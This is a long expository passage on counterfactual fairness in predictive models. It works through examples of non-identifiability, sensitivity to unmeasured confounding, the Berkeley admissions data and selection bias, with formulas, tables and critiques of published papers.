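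A fair predictor can also be judged unfair. Consider a predictor that returns X for group 0 and 1 − X for group 1. Our applicant, who is in group 0, gets a prediction of 1.2. If ρ = −1, she would score −0.2 in group 1, and the predictor would again return 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2. The predictor is therefore fair to her, and by the same calculation to everyone else. An analyst who assumed ρ = 1 would give her a counterfactual score of 2.2 and a prediction of −1.2, and would call the predictor unfair. If ρ really were −1, the people who score well in group 1 would have scored badly in group 0, which is why a fair predictor marks them down, perverse as that looks.

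### Which predictors are fair under every model?

One safe choice would be a predictor that passes for every value of ρ. In this example, the only such predictor is a constant predictor, which returns the same number for everybody.

To see why, take any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The applicant's record fixes her U₀ but leaves her U₁ uncertain, and it could be any number at all. Her score in group 1 could therefore be any number too. Her actual prediction is one definite number, so to be fair to her the predictor must return that number for every score in group 1. The same goes for an applicant from group 0 with any other score. All of them must therefore get the number that the predictor returns throughout group 1, so it returns one number for everybody. (The predictor may toss a coin instead, as long as the odds are the same for all.)

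This result shows that no useful predictor built on the test score passes exactly, even if the school learns that ρ is 0.9. In this example, a school that wants to use test scores must either assert an extreme value of ρ or accept some unfairness. The mean squared change is then more informative than the verdict, because it distinguishes a failure of 0.2 from a worse failure of 4.

Suppose the school has also recorded something that A does not affect, such as each applicant's month of birth. A predictor based on month of birth alone is fair at every ρ. It is also fair under any other equations for the test score, because the proof of Lemma 1 uses only the absence of a path of arrows from A to month of birth. The advantage of the Level 1 approach that Kusner and colleagues describe is that the predictor stays fair in every model with that graph, so the school does not have to guess at individual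 counterfactuals. However, month of birth is probably a poor predictor of first-year grades.

Even this guarantee holds only if the graph is correct. Emadi gives two models that show why experiments may not establish whether a missing arrow belongs in the graph. To adapt them to the law school example, suppose that A and U are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and that applicants also sit an interview. In one model, applicants pass if U = 1, whatever their group. In the other, members of group 0 pass if U = 1 and members of group 1 pass if U = 0. Half of each group passes in both models, and half would pass in any experiment that assigned groups.

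If group has no effect on the interview, a predictor based on the result is fair by Lemma 1. Under the rival model, every applicant would have had the opposite result in the other group. Emadi proves that no number of experiments that set variables to fixed values can tell such models apart. With m separate pairs of this kind, there are 2^m different sets of counterfactual answers, all with identical experimental results, so twenty pairs allow more than a million.

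Researchers often exclude the rival model by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. The rival model violates this assumption because group affects the interview result, yet the two are independent. It seems reasonable to treat such perfect cancellation as an unlikely coincidence. But faithfulness doesn't help rule out values of ρ, since A and the test score are correlated at every value and none requires such a coincidence.

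### The general result

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the problem in the ρ example is general. Their Proposition 4 applies when the protected attribute affects the outcome through at least one intermediate variable, as race might affect grades through test scores. In such cases, the quantities behind counterfactual fairness are not identifiable from observational data, even if there are no hidden common causes and the analyst knows the complete graph.

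They illustrate this with a startup that sets its employees' salaries. In the report's notation, A is sex (0 for women and 1 for men), X is a performance rating and Y is the salary. The scales for X and Y allow negative values. The true process M\* and an alternative M′ are as follows.

$$
\begin{aligned}
M^*:\quad & A = U_A, & X &= -A + U_X, & Y &= A + X + U_Y\\
M':\quad & A = U_A, & X &= -A + (-1)^A\,U_X, & Y &= A + X + U_Y
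\end{aligned}
$$

U_A is a fair coin toss, and U_X and U_Y are standard normal. All three are independent.

The two models differ only in the factor (−1)^A, which equals 1 for women and −1 for men, so M′ reverses the sign of U_X for men. Reversing the sign of a standard normal variable doesn't change its distribution, so men's ratings have mean −1 and variance 1 under both models. The salary equation is also the same, so the two models generate identically distributed data. Their graphs also have the same arrows, from A to X, from A to Y and from X to Y.

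A woman with a rating of 1.5 has U_X = 1.5 and a salary of 1.5 + U_Y. The table shows what would have happened had she been a man.

| Model | Rating as a man | Salary as a man | Change in salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| M\* | 0.5 | 1.5 + U_Y | 0 |
| M′ | −2.5 | −1.5 + U_Y | −3 |

Under M\*, a man gets one point more for being male but has a rating one point lower, and the two cancel for everyone. Under M′, an employee's salary as a man minus their salary as a woman is −2U_X, which is nonzero for almost everyone. M\* and M′ are the earlier cases ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, except that belonging to group 1 now lowers the intermediate variable.

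Silva objects that Plečko and Bareinboim's salary example contains no predictor. Y is a salary that the company has already set, whereas counterfactual fairness constrains predictions. This is a fair point against another argument they base on M\*, that the criterion misses direct discrimination when an opposite effect offsets it. It doesn't affect the argument about identifiability. Silva notes that the fair predictor under M\* would be U_X, which equals A + X. Under M′, this predictor returns 1.5 for the woman but would return −1.5 had she been a man. The verdict on the predictor therefore depends on which model is used, as it does for the salary.

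### How much does a graph buy?

The same work contains a theorem about which causal quantities can be identified from a known graph, again assuming no hidden common causes among the main groups of variables. In admissions, the identifiable quantities include the average effect of group membership on all applicants, on applicants from one group, and on applicants who share a characteristic that group membership does not influence. The effect cannot be identified for a single person, or for applicants who share a characteristic that group membership may have changed, such as a test score. The exception is when the graph has no path for the effect, which must then be zero.

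The ρ example fits this pattern. If everyone in group 0 moved to group 1, the average change in X − A would be zero at every ρ, and the school can work that out from its data. Among group 0 applicants who scored 1.2, the average change would be 1.2(ρ − 1), which could be anything from 0 to −2.4. The school can't narrow that range, because the answer depends on how an applicant's score in one group relates to the score they would have had in the other, and nobody observes both. Counterfactual fairness is also a claim about people with a particular record, test score included, so the school's data can't settle it either.

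In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim therefore question whether the criterion can be used to detect bias in any practical setting. They argue that supplying the full model, as Kusner and colleagues require, takes far more knowledge than drawing a graph. The analyst might have to read the minds of the decision-makers or see inside a company's confidential systems.

That seems right about the amount of knowledge required. The proposition shows that the graph and the data are not enough, but it doesn't show that the criterion is unusable, because an analyst may have grounds for assuming more. For example, rank preservation, which assumes that a person keeps the same percentile within the group, would fix ρ at 1. An analyst can also report the range of results that the data allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this, on the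 grounds that data and a true graph usually leave counterfactual probabilities undetermined.

The analyst cannot present the extra assumption as a finding. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, points out that even randomized experiments cannot falsify many counterfactual statements, yet ideas of fairness to individuals rest on them. His framework keeps everything that experiments could establish and lets the analyst choose how a person's outcomes in the different conditions are related. In the test score example, the analyst keeps the two distributions of scores and chooses ρ without estimating it, since there is nothing to estimate.

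### Would fairness on average be enough?

A natural response is to drop individual counterfactuals and require only that group membership make no difference on average. For a yes-or-no prediction, the probability of a "yes" across all applicants would have to stay the same whichever group an intervention put them in. This requirement is attractive because the two probabilities are identifiable when the graph is known and there are no hidden common causes, and one could check them directly where experiments are possible.

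Kusner and colleagues reject this requirement because opposite effects can cancel, with half of the people gaining from a change of group and half losing.

The test score example is one such case. Suppose the school admits every applicant with X − A above zero. It then admits half of each group, and it would admit half of all applicants if we set everyone's group to 0 or to 1. The average requirement therefore holds at every ρ. But the share of applicants whose decision would have been different in the other group is arccos(ρ)/π, a standard result for pairs of normal variables.

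| ρ | Admission rate in either group | Applicants whose decision would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |

At ρ = −1, the school would have made the opposite admission decision for every applicant if that applicant had belonged to the other group.

In practice, cancellation on this scale may often be unlikely, so that a zero average means hardly anyone is affected. But Kusner and colleagues call this "just a counterfactual claim in disguise". In the example, it is the claim that ρ is close to 1, which neither the averages nor any experiment can support. Even at ρ = 0.9, about one applicant in seven would have received a different decision.

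Checking whether the averages are equal is still useful, because counterfactual fairness implies that they are. Unequal averages prove that a predictor is counterfactually unfair to somebody, without any assumption about ρ.

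## How much do hidden common causes change the verdict?

In the examples so far, we mostly assumed that the background variable U is independent of A, so that the gap between the group averages gives the effect of A on the test score. If something unobserved influences both A and the score, the gap combines the effect of A with the association created by that hidden cause.

Suppose A records whether an applicant's family immigrated, and the parents' education, which the school doesn't know, influences both immigration and test scores. Scores still arise as X = A + U, where U has variance 1 in each group but now averages 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. Average scores therefore differ by 1.5 points, of which A causes only 1. A school that assumes no unmeasured confounding attributes all 1.5 points to A, fits X = 1.5A + U, and adopts the predictor X − 1.5A.

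The applicant with A = 0 and X = 1.2 gets a prediction of 1.2. She would have scored 2.2 in the other group, and the predictor would have returned 0.7. In terms of the true U, the school's fitted error term is U − 0.5A, which depends on A, so Lemma 1 doesn't apply to it.

The school's data don't reveal this, just as they don't reveal a wrong ρ. The fitted error has the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. The table shows four ways the same gap could arise, and how much each predictor's output changes when an applicant moves from group 0 to group 1.

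| Points caused by A | Points from the hidden cause | Change in X | Change in X − 1.5A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

When A is changed, the raw score changes by the part of the gap that A causes. The corrected score changes by the rest of the gap, which comes from the hidden cause. If the hidden cause accounts for more than half of the gap, the corrected score is less fair than the raw score.

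### Sensitivity analysis

Statisticians usually deal with hidden causes through sensitivity analysis. They assume a hidden cause of a certain strength, recompute the result, and repeat with stronger causes until the conclusion changes. Experts then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible. The method goes back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied the idea to counterfactual fairness. (Kusner and Silva, two authors of the original criterion, were among them.) Their main example is again the law school data, with race as A, grade-point average as G and the entrance test score as L:

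$$G = f_G(A) + \epsilon_G, \qquad L = f_L(A, G) + \epsilon_L$$

The functions are polynomials and the error terms ε are normal. The paper compares two versions of these equations. In Model A, the analyst's fitted model, the two errors are independent (the "A" here does not refer to the attribute). In Model B, which stands in for the true process, the errors have a correlation p, as they would if something unrecorded, such as a student's health, affected both grades and test scores.

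The data do not determine p, so the analyst chooses a value. With p fixed, the analyst can estimate the other parameters.

1. Fit Model A to the data and compute each student's two errors as residuals.
2. Train a predictor h to predict first-year grades from these errors. By Lemma 1, it is fair under Model A.
3. Fit Model B with the chosen p, and compute each student's errors under that model.
4. Change A, keep Model B's errors, and recompute G and then L. These are the "true" counterfactual scores.
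5. Put the counterfactual scores through Model A's equations, as a school using Model A would, to get a new pair of errors. Apply h to them.
6. Average the squared change in prediction over all n students.

The result is the paper's measure of counterfactual unfairness, CFU:

$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(\hat\epsilon_i) - h(\hat\epsilon_i')\big)^2$$

Here ε̂ᵢ are the errors Model A assigns to student i's actual record, and ε̂ᵢ′ are the errors it assigns to the counterfactual record.

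CFU is the same kind of quantity as the mean squared change 2(1 − ρ) in the earlier example, but p and ρ are different correlations. The correlation ρ relates an applicant's standing in group 0 to her standing in group 1, while p relates her grades to her test score within one group. Both models in the paper have additive errors, so they assume ρ = 1.

An analyst who assumes that p is at most p_max wants the largest CFU within that limit. According to the paper, with two errors this maximum occurs at p_max, so the analyst can compute CFU on a grid of values. The analyst can also decide how much unfairness is unacceptable and find the smallest p that produces it.

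With more variables there is a whole matrix P of correlations between errors, and the search becomes an optimization problem:

$$\max_P \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CFU}_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{jj} = 1,\ \ |P_{jk}| \le p_{\max}$$

The analyst can also fix some correlations at zero. Setting all the others to the limit doesn't always work, because correlations constrain one another. For example, if one error has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two can't be uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore start from small random values and adjust the matrix step by step in whichever direction raises CFU. They acknowledge that the search may miss the worst case because the problem has local maxima, and that their formula for P does not guarantee a valid correlation matrix.

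### The two experiments

On the law school data, CFU rose noticeably as p moved away from 0, rose only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster again. The authors suspected that a small misspecification of the model caused the early jump. They attributed the late rise to numerical instability, since the fitting breaks down as the two errors become almost perfectly correlated. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones, which the authors regard as a peculiarity of this dataset.

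The second experiment used the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service. The authors averaged the answers to related questions into indices of satisfaction with the job, managers and the organization, and predicted each respondent's overall health from these. In their causal graph, race, the protected attribute, affects all three kinds of satisfaction, satisfaction with the organization affects the other two, and satisfaction with managers affects job satisfaction. All three errors could be correlated. The curve had the same shape, with an early rise, a plateau and another small rise at the end.

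In his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) presents the same results but explains them slightly differently. He no longer mentions misspecification, notes that CFU should be 0 at p = 0, and says only that he cannot exclude numerical instability above 0.9.

### Why the curves should be flat

The paper's equations imply that CFU should be 0 at every p, not just at p = 0. Suppose the true process is G = A + ε_G and L = A + G + ε_L, where the errors each have variance 1 and have correlation 0.5. An analyst who assumes independent errors regresses L on A and G. The correlation biases both coefficients, so the fitted equation is L = 0.5A + 1.5G plus an error.

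Changing a student's group from 0 to 1 raises G by 1 and L by 2, with half of the rise in L coming directly from A and half through G. The fitted error, L − 0.5A − 1.5G, changes by 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 because the mistakes in the two coefficients cancel. The fitted error equals ε_L − 0.5ε_G, a mixture of true errors that A does not affect, so a predictor built on it is fair by Lemma 1. The same cancellation occurs for any p and any data, as long as the equation for L includes G and every term in A that appears in the equation for G.

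So the curves probably don't measure the effect of hidden causes. Kilbertus and colleagues fitted both models with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients toward zero, and shrunken coefficients don't necessarily cancel. The penalty, perhaps together with numerical error, seems the most likely source of the unfairness they found.

A hidden cause of G and L can still do harm if the analyst has left out an arrow. Suppose race affects L only through G, so that L = G + ε_L, and the analyst regresses L on G alone. With groups of equal size, the fitted coefficient is 1.4 instead of 1, and a change of group moves the fitted error by 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The school would get a warning in this case, because the average fitted error also differs by 0.4 between the groups. It would get no such warning if the hidden cause influenced A, as parents' education did above. Kilbertus and colleagues say their method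 could be extended to that case with some extra steps, but neither experiment does so.

### The comparison with ordinary predictors

In both experiments, the authors also trained two ordinary predictors, one that used all the variables, including race, and one that left race out. The fair predictor's CFU stayed below the unfairness of both at every level of confounding. The authors conclude that, even under high confounding, counterfactually fair predictors lose less fairness than standard ones.

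However, the experiments measured the two predictors differently. For the fair predictor, CFU is the change in its output when race changes under Model B. For an ordinary predictor, the paper reports the mean squared distance between its output and the fair predictor's output on the actual records. This calculation doesn't change anyone's race or use Model B. The paper's justification is that deviation from fair predictions is what matters in practice.

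Distance from the fair predictor's output can badly mismeasure counterfactual unfairness. A predictor that gives every student the same grade is fair, yet it lies far from that output. In the simplest example, where scores are X = A + U, changing A moves the predictor X by one point for everybody, so its mean squared change is 1. Its mean squared distance from the fair predictor X − A is only 0.5 if the groups are of equal size, because the two predictors agree for everyone in group 0. A proper comparison would also measure how much the ordinary predictors change under Model B's counterfactuals.

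The fair predictor would probably rank as fairer in that comparison too, since its CFU should be 0 when the hidden causes don't influence race. But the ranking doesn't cover hidden causes that do influence race, and the table of test scores shows that the raw score can be the fairer of the two in that case.

### Direct discrimination at Berkeley

Hidden causes that don't influence A matter more when the question is about one causal path. In the example with G and L, the analyst got the total effect of A on L right (0.5 + 1.5 = 2) but estimated the direct effect as 0.5 when it is 1. Anyone who considers only the direct effect unfair would therefore underestimate the unfairness by half.

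The Berkeley admissions case has this structure. The original 1975 analysis compared applicants within departments and concluded that the admissions committee showed no pattern of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal objected that this comparison misleads if an unrecorded factor, such as state of residence, influences both an applicant's choice of department and their chance of admission. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, later papers that used the example generally ignored his objection.

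The paper tests for a direct effect of sex while allowing for any hidden cause of that kind. If sex has no direct effect, each applicant would either get into a given department or not, whatever his or her sex. The test adds two shares. The first is the share of men or the share of women who applied there and got in, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the shares who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect, these shares describe different kinds of applicant, so they can't add up to more than 100%.

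The authors applied the test to the six largest departments and found no violation in a million draws from the posterior distribution. This doesn't establish that the committee was fair, because some models that fit the data have a direct effect of sex and others don't. The authors therefore call the question "undecidable". The test also has little power here. For a violation to occur, the share of men who applied to one department and the share of women who applied to it must add up to more than 100%, which is unlikely with six departments.

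### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, address hidden causes that influence the protected attribute. In one of their examples, a bank protects immigrant workers. An applicant's race may be related to both immigration and credit history, but in various countries the law forbids the bank to record it.

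Their criterion is a set of group averages, not counterfactual fairness. They split the difference in outcomes between groups into a direct effect of A, an indirect effect through intermediate variables, and a spurious part that A does not cause. A hidden cause may link A to the outcome, to the intermediate variables or to the other recorded background factors. They do not assume additive errors.

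A parameter Γ ≥ 1 limits the strength of the hidden causes. For an attribute with two values, Γ = 2 means that learning the hidden cause could at most double or halve a person's odds of belonging to group 1, given the recorded background factors. Γ = 1 means there is no unmeasured confounding. For a given Γ, the method bounds the parts of each effect that the data don't determine, then combines them with the parts that the data do determine to get a lower and an upper bound on the effect. It then trains a neural network to predict as accurately as possible while keeping the worst case for each effect below a chosen threshold.

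The test used simulated data and a threshold of 0.02. It compared the robust network with a standard one and a "naive" one that aimed for fairness but assumed no hidden causes. The table gives the average bounds from five runs at the second of four confounding levels, with a hidden cause linking A and the outcome.

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
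| Naive | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came from making fairness a goal at all. The robust network reduced the direct effect by about a further 0.05, which is no larger than the naive network's standard deviation between runs.

The robust network was also less accurate. Schröder and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. At the second confounding level, the standard network scored 0.82 and the robust one 0.76. At the third level, the standard network scored 0.80 and the robust one 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. A network with a score that low is fair mainly because its predictions carry little information about anyone.

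The simulation may also be a weak test of robustness to confounding. In the published equations, the hidden cause is normally distributed with a variance of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, and the "confounding level" is its mean. Raising the level therefore shifts everyone by nearly the same amount, and a factor that hardly varies between people can't create much association between A and the outcome.

The authors also predicted prison sentences for drug offenses from a US survey of inmates, with race as the protected attribute, prison history as the intermediate variable and Γ = 2. They treated citizenship and the family's criminal history as hidden. The standard network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust network predicted similar sentences for both groups. This shows that the training works on real records, but not that the bounds contain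 the true effects, which are unknown.

Even bounds of exactly zero would not establish counterfactual fairness, since they concern only averages.

### How strong a hidden cause is plausible?

Every such analysis depends on the limit the analyst sets. Schröder and colleagues suggest basing it on recorded variables, for instance by assuming that no hidden cause is stronger than the strongest known one. If nobody can name a limit, the analyst can raise Γ until the bounds include zero and report that value.

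Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) used the first approach in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* to study who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug. They wanted to compare treatment rates between racial groups among patients who would have died without the drug. They estimated the risk of death without treatment from records that predate the drug. They found a racial gap in treatment that was too large to be explained by hidden factors as strong as important recorded ones.

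*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar figure, the robustness value. It is the smallest share of the variance in both the attribute and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The study compares it with the shares that the strongest recorded causes explain. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a single number between −1 and 1 to represent the association that hidden factors produce between cause and outcome. This number resembles the p of Kilbertus and colleagues but also covers hidden causes of the attribute. The method applies only to average effects, not to fairness to individuals.

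Switching from causal to statistical fairness criteria would not remove the need for sensitivity analysis. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) ran sensitivity analyses of common statistical fairness measures on 14 benchmark datasets. They found that realistic amounts of error from flawed outcome measures, unrepresentative samples or the side effects of an institution's other policies can make a fairness measure uninformative, though demographic parity was the most robust.

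A comparison with recorded causes is limited by which causes were recorded. A school that has recorded only test scores and group membership has nothing to compare with the influence of parents' education. Even a school with many records would have to argue that it had measured the most important causes, which the robustness value can't show.

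## What does a passed test show when the data cover only selected people?

A law school has records only of people who applied, and a bank has records only of people who asked for a loan. Even if no hidden cause influences both the protected attribute A and the test scores, the way people get into the data can create a link between A and the background variables U. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (2022) that this undermines most of the causal models used in fairness research.

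### The randomized-trial assumption

Nearly all of those models assume that the error terms are independent and that A has no causes in common with the other variables. We can call a model with both properties a standard model. In a standard model, U is independent of A. Write X_a for the features a person would have if A were set to a. They depend only on U and on the fixed value a, so they are independent of A as well:

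$$X_a \perp A \quad \text{for every value } a$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and statisticians call this condition ignorability. It implies that if we moved everyone in group 0 to group 1, their scores would have the same distribution as those of the people already in group 1.

We expect ignorability to hold in a randomized trial. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the untreated patients would on average have responded to it as the treated patients did, so comparing the two groups gives the drug's effect. But nobody randomizes sex among law school applicants. For these applicants, ignorability means that the men, had they been born women, would still have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied, and that their grades and scores would have looked just like those of the women who did apply.

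Fawkes and colleagues doubt this, because some of those men might have been put off a legal career. They add a more extreme example from the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education. Most men at college then would probably not have gone if they had been born women, so they would have had no college grades.

Ignorability concerns whole groups, so it is weaker than the assumptions about individuals discussed earlier. In the example with the correlation ρ, it held at every ρ, so the school could at least trust its group averages, which it can't do without ignorability.

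### The applicant with a disability

Suppose A records a severe disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who finishes college and applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have been among the strongest applicants without it. But a standard model implies that, without the disability, these applicants would have looked like the others. Fawkes and colleagues object that a predictor based on such a model treats the exceptional candidate as an average one.

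Suppose X = A + U holds in the whole population, and group 0 has the disability, which lowers each person's X by one point. Let U follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so U is never negative and higher values are rarer. Among people whose U is above some cutoff, the amount above the cutoff has the same exponential distribution.

Now suppose that people apply only if they score above 2, which requires a U above 2 in group 0 and above 1 in group 1. In both groups, applicants' scores then equal 2 plus an exponentially distributed amount, so the two distributions are identical. A school that sees only applicants would conclude that the disability has no effect on scores and that the raw score X is a fair predictor. In fact, an applicant with the disability who scored 2.5 would have scored 3.5 without it, which would have moved her from the 39th percentile among applicants to the 78th.

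The table shows the result for different cutoffs. In each row, the school treats the gap between the applicants' average scores as the effect of A and subtracts it from the scores of group 1. The last column shows how much the resulting prediction would change if an applicant moved from group 0 to group 1.

| Cutoff for applying | Share of group 0 who apply | Share of group 1 who apply | Gap in average scores | Change in the "fair" prediction |
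|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 0 | 1 |

The school's model fits the applicants' data perfectly in every row. Any selection makes the verdict wrong in this case, though mild selection makes it only slightly wrong.

Silva disputes the disability example. He compares two applicants with the same score, only one of whom has the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high as the other without it. A reasonable counterfactually fair predictor will therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other, and so account for how exceptional that applicant is.

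That is right if the causal model is right. If the two applicants both scored 2.5, the predictor X − A gives her 2.5 and him 1.5. But the school that fitted its model to applicants with a cutoff of 2 estimates that the disability has no effect, so it gives both of them 2.5. Silva's reply defends the criterion, but the complaint is about the predictor a school would actually get.

### When can a standard model be right?

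Fawkes and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a standard model describes the whole population. They take A to be sex at birth, which is close to random. They leave out race because they think ignorability is unreasonable for race in any population. If a person lacks a feature, such as college grades, the model gives that feature a blank value. S = 1 for people in the data.

Their Proposition 2 states that some standard model of the selected people has the true counterfactuals if and only if ignorability holds among those people:

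$$X_a \perp A \mid S = 1 \quad \text{for every value } a$$

The "only if" part holds because counterfactuals from a standard model always satisfy ignorability, so they can't match true counterfactuals that violate it. To prove the "if" part, the paper builds a model whose background variables are each person's true features under every value of A. This construction requires those features to be jointly independent of A, which is slightly more than the stated condition. The criticism of existing models depends only on the "only if" part.

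Proposition 3 turns this into a condition on selection. Write S_a for whether a person would be in the data if A were set to a. For every record x that occurs in group a,

$$\frac{P(S_a = 1 \mid x, a)}{P(S = 1 \mid a)} = \frac{P(S_{a'} = 1 \mid x, a)}{P(S = 1 \mid a')}$$

The left side is the chance that a person with this record is selected, divided by her group's selection rate. The right side is the chance that she would have been selected had she belonged to the other group, divided by that group's selection rate. Selection itself must therefore be counterfactually fair, up to a constant factor. For example, the condition would hold if being born female halved everyone's chance of applying, regardless of how strong a candidate they were.

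The equality fails when a cutoff on scores determines who applies. With a cutoff of 2, someone in group 0 who scored 1.5 doesn't apply, so the left side is 0. In group 1 she would have scored 2.5 and applied, so the right side is 1/0.37, or about 2.7.

An analyst who uses a standard model could offer one of three justifications, listed here from the strongest assumption about the data to the weakest:

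1. **No selection.** The data cover everyone, as a census would.
2. **Harmless selection.** The data leave people out, but not in a way that ties A to their features. A random sample qualifies. So does a survey that deliberately includes extra women, if it picks them at random.
3. **Exact balance.** Selection depends on sex and on the features, but in such a way that the equation above still holds. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel exactly.

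Law school applicants are neither the whole population nor a random sample of it, since grades and test scores affect who applies. Exact balance is the only remaining possibility, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect it. The data are also more selective than their discussion suggests. The predictor is meant for applicants, but the survey that Kusner and colleagues used covers law students, all of whom had been admitted and had enrolled. If admissions offices favored one sex, admission would be a further stage of selection that depends on A.

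In the later paper *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes and colleagues found selection in 85% of the 14 fairness benchmark datasets they examined. They also point out that the right comparison population isn't always obvious. If women know that a firm discriminates against them, few will apply, and the firm's hiring may look fair relative to its applicants.

### A test on three datasets

Selection usually depends on unknown counterfactuals, but the equation in Proposition 3 has one consequence that an analyst can check. Rearranged, it states that a person's chance of selection equals her chance in the other group multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. No chance can exceed 1, so her actual chance can't exceed that ratio:

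$$P(S = 1 \mid x, a) \le \frac{P(S = 1 \mid a)}{P(S = 1 \mid a')} = \frac{P(a \mid S = 1)\,P(a')}{P(a' \mid S = 1)\,P(a)}$$

The right side depends only on each group's share of the data and of the population. If women with some record x have a chance of selection above this limit, no standard model has the true counterfactuals. The table gives the limits for three datasets popular in fairness research.

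| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes, 1994) | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 |
| Law school (US, 1998) | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.789 |
| German Credit (1994) | 31% | 51.6% | 0.421 |

The Adult dataset has 48,842 records and is usually used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Women were less than half as likely as men to be in the data, with a ratio of (0.33 × 0.491)/(0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475. This ratio is also the limit on a woman's chance of selection if the equation holds. Fawkes and colleagues describe the data as census records, filtered to keep people who worked some hours and earned more than $100. Any woman in the census who met these conditions was certain to be included, so her chance was 1, which is above the limit. For the equation to hold, her chance of selection as a man would have had to be 1/0.475, or about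 2.1, which is impossible.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data to the Current Population Survey, which samples about 60,000 households. An American woman who met the conditions therefore had only a small chance of being included, so the data don't violate the inequality as stated. We can repair the argument by treating the people surveyed as the population, provided the survey sampled people roughly at random. Among them, women who meet the conditions are selected with probability 1, and the limit is still about 0.475. Small errors in the population shares don't matter, because they would still leave the limit below 1.

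The correction also shows why passing the test is no evidence for a model. In the disability example with a cutoff of 2, the limit for group 0 is about 0.37. People in group 0 who score above 2 are certain to apply, so the test correctly rejects every standard model. Suppose the school keeps records for only a random tenth of its applicants. Nobody's chance of being in the data then exceeds 0.1, so the inequality holds. But the scores have the same distribution as before, so the fitted model is just as wrong. Fawkes and colleagues therefore refer an analyst whose data pass the test back to the three justifications.

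For the other two datasets, the paper gives the limits but no rule that makes anyone's inclusion certain. The correct limit for the law school data is 0.789, as calculated in the appendix, not the 0.753 printed in the table. Most people who take the law school entrance test presumably intend to apply, so the chance of inclusion for women with high scores might well exceed 0.789, but the paper doesn't estimate it. The case against standard models for these datasets therefore rests on the lack of a justification.

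The result for Adult also affects variants of the criterion that forbid only some causal paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, for example, includes an experiment on Adult, and the usual proofs that path-specific effects are identifiable assume independent errors.

### What remains of the verdict

If no standard model is right, then U depends on A in the correct model, and records of selected people don't show what that dependence is. The school would need data about people who did not apply, or an assumption about them.

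A standard model's counterfactuals are still unreliable if they are read as describing only people who would have been in the data either way. Fawkes and colleagues argue that nobody can tell who those people are, just as nobody can tell which patients would have survived under both treatments in a medical trial where some die before it ends. In the disability example with a cutoff of 2, 63% of group 1 applicants would not have applied if they had had the disability, so this reading leaves them out. It also gives the wrong answer for the rest, because they too would have lost a point from the disability, and the fitted model puts the loss at zero.

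Alternatively, the counterfactuals might describe a change of sex at the moment of application. Grades and test scores come before that moment, so they should not change. The right calculation would then switch the entry for A and leave X unchanged, which is the shortcut that differs from counterfactual fairness.

Fawkes and colleagues show in Proposition 6 of their 2022 paper that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under a standard model satisfies demographic parity, a statistical property, on the data. This follows from ignorability, which every standard model implies. They conclude that, in many settings, using a standard model "will only give us demographic parity".

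A predictor that is fair under the true process may not even satisfy parity. All such predictors satisfy it if and only if ignorability holds among the selected people (Corollary 7). With a cutoff of 2, the truly fair predictor X − A averages 3 for applicants from group 0 and 2 for applicants from group 1, because people in group 0 need a higher U to apply. A parity check would reject this predictor and pass the raw score, which is unfair to every applicant. Unequal averages refute counterfactual fairness when ignorability holds, but may not do so under selection.

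Parity on the data may not last, either. Silva calls the paper excellent but thinks it does not go far enough, because selection often changes between training and use. If the school trains its predictor, X, when the cutoff is 2, and an outreach program then lowers the cutoff to 0.5, X would average 1.5 for applicants from group 0 and 2 for those from group 1.

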